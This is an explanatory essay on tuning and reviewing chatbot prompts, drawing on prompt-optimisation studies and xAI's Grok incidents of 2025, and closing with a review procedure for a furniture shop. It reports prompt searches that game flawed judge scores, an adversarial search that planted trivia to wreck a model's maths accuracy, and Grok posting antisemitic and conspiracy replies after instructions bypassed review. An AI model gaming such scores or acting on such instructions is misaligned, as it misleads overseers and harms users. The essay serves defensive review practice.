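People still choose the goal, the labelled examples and the score in prompt search, even though Zha and colleagues list it as automated and nobody has to write the winning prompt. In the privacy task, someone had to decide how much a leaked name should count against a more useful answer. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026), which deals with reviews of research evidence, penalises some errors more than others in its score. A program can optimise for those penalties, but it can't determine how bad each error would be for the people who rely on the review.

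The same protocol recommends using this score only for tuning, and reporting final results on separate records with ordinary measures such as accuracy. Separate records are needed because the best score among many prompts is usually partly luck. Suppose 20 prompts each handle 80% of messages correctly, and the shop tests each on a different random set of 50. The highest score will typically be about 90%, although the prompt that earned it is no better than the others. In the maths study, a rival method called SkillOpt raised accuracy from 78% to 84% on the problems it used to choose between prompts. On new problems the gain was only 0.4 points, which could be chance.

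### Prompts that fit a flawed score

Separate test examples don't help if the score itself is wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several such failures from months of running prompt searches, mostly for legal and commercial documents. In one case, a program tuning the prompt of a judge model that rated code from 1 to 5 replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced text with no ratings, and the software silently recorded a 3 for everything. The average distance from the reference ratings fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the program chose the prompt with the placeholder as the best one.

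Rating everything 3 can score well because 3 is never far from the experts' ratings. If experts rate three pieces of code 2, 3 and 4, a constant rating of 3 is off by only 0.67 on average, and giving it doesn't require reading the code.

Wrong labels can do similar damage. In another of Wahi's cases, the program deleted correct compliance rules from a prompt because doing so made the prompt agree with a corrupted label. In a third case, from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a judge checked a system's reasons for its decisions. A new prompt used vocabulary the judge favoured, and the pass rate for reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

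These are one engineer's reports from small test sets, so they don't show how often such failures happen, only that they can happen without any intention to cheat, because the search keeps whatever scores well. Wahi's remedy is to add fixed checks that a judge's approval can't override. For example, a check that every output contains a rating would have rejected the empty rubric.

However, a fixed check can't cover a preference nobody has stated. The tuned prompt in the maths study told the model to give only the final answer, without the explanation that used to follow its reasoning. That suits a test that scores only the answer, but a student might have wanted the explanation.

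### Reading the prompt and reading the replies

The advantage of a prompt over a model's internal numbers is that a person can read it. Anyone at the shop would notice if a rubric had vanished. But tuned prompts can be long. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA expanded a hand-written prompt from 358 tokens to 1,599 for gains of 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points on two measures. The shop might reasonably decide that such gains don't justify checking four times as much text.

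A short, readable prompt can have effects that no reader would expect. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective to search for harmless-looking additions that made a model worse at competition maths. The search produced trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, scattered among the normal instructions, and GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. The instructions used a placeholder to show where the final answer should go, and the model mostly copied the placeholder instead of filling it in. A reviewer who read only the prompt might have dismissed the trivia as pointless but safe, but reading five of the model's replies would have revealed the problem.

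### Three changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers public posts on the social network X. Three times in 2025, a change to its standing instructions caused behaviour that xAI had to explain publicly.

In February 2025, an xAI employee added a line to Grok's instructions telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", and Grok stopped using such sources. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had thought the change would help and hadn't asked anyone to confirm it (Fortune, 2025). Users found the line because xAI let them read the instructions.

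On May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, for which there is little evidence, in reply to unrelated questions. One user had asked why business software is hard to replace. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation and got round the company's review process. The change told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, but xAI didn't publish the wording. The company promised to do three things:

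- publish Grok's prompts on the website GitHub, where the public could comment on each change
- add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review
- have a team on duty day and night to deal with bad replies that automated systems missed.

On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. A software update the night before had added a set of old instructions that xAI no longer used, and they stayed active for 16 hours. After experimenting with the wording, xAI blamed three of them:

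- Grok should tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in its response.
- It should "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" and not repeat what the post had already said.

xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to favour engaging replies over its core values and to match the tone of hateful threads. The company deleted the old instructions and tested Grok on simulations of the posts that had set it off. It also said that it had added monitoring tools and new steps before release, without describing them in detail.

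xAI blamed only the old lines in its statement, but another change may also have contributed. PolitiFact notes that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

### What a reviewer could have caught

Anyone who read a few sampled replies before release would almost certainly have noticed the May change, because Grok was bringing up South Africa in so many unrelated conversations. But xAI already had a review process, and someone had bypassed it. Requiring human approval for prompt changes works only if the software blocks any prompt that nobody has approved.

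The July lines would have been harder to catch. "Keep it engaging" looks harmless, and replies to ordinary posts might have looked fine too. A reviewer would have needed to read replies in threads that were already hateful. The reviewer would also have needed to see the complete text that reached the model, because the lines came from a code update, not an edit to the prompt. The prompts xAI published were not a substitute, since xAI updated them by hand and the programmer Simon Willison found that they had never included the line about offending people.

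Good instructions can't prevent every bad reply either, so someone has to keep reading replies after release. In March 2026, X was again investigating racist posts that Grok had written in response to users' prompts, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026).

### A procedure for changing the chatbot's prompt

The furniture shop needs only a small version of this process:

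1. An employee who knows the shop's policy writes the change, the reason for it and a few messages that should now get a different reply. If a program searches for the wording, the employee supplies the labelled examples and the score.
2. A second employee tests the old and new prompts on the same messages, none of which anyone used for tuning. This person also reads 100 randomly chosen replies from the new version, enough to have a 95% chance of seeing a problem that affects 3% of replies. Another 50 should come from difficult situations, such as angry customers and questions about load limits.
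3. The owner reads the changed lines and the worst replies, then approves or rejects the change. Nobody approves their own wording.
4. The software checks that the complete text sent to the model matches the approved version, and keeps the previous version so that the shop can restore it at once.
5. The second employee reads a sample of real replies each day for the first week and can restore the old prompt without asking.

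People should do another review when the model changes, even if the prompt stays the same. The evidence is mixed on whether prompts tuned on one model work well on others. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts tuned on Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points. But in *Beyond the Answer* (2026), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3.2 didn't reliably help other models, and hand-written ones worked better for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

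New tools and new code are also reasons for a review. According to xAI's account in Willison (2025), when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and picked up a viral meme about having called itself "MechaHitler". xAI then added a line to the prompt telling it not to trust outside sources about its own identity. xAI's current safety framework lists an updated model, a serious incident and a riskier use of the model as possible triggers for new evaluations (xAI, 2026).

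For the shop, the list should also include policy changes. When the refund rule changes, the owner should approve the new line in the prompt and the new reference answers together.
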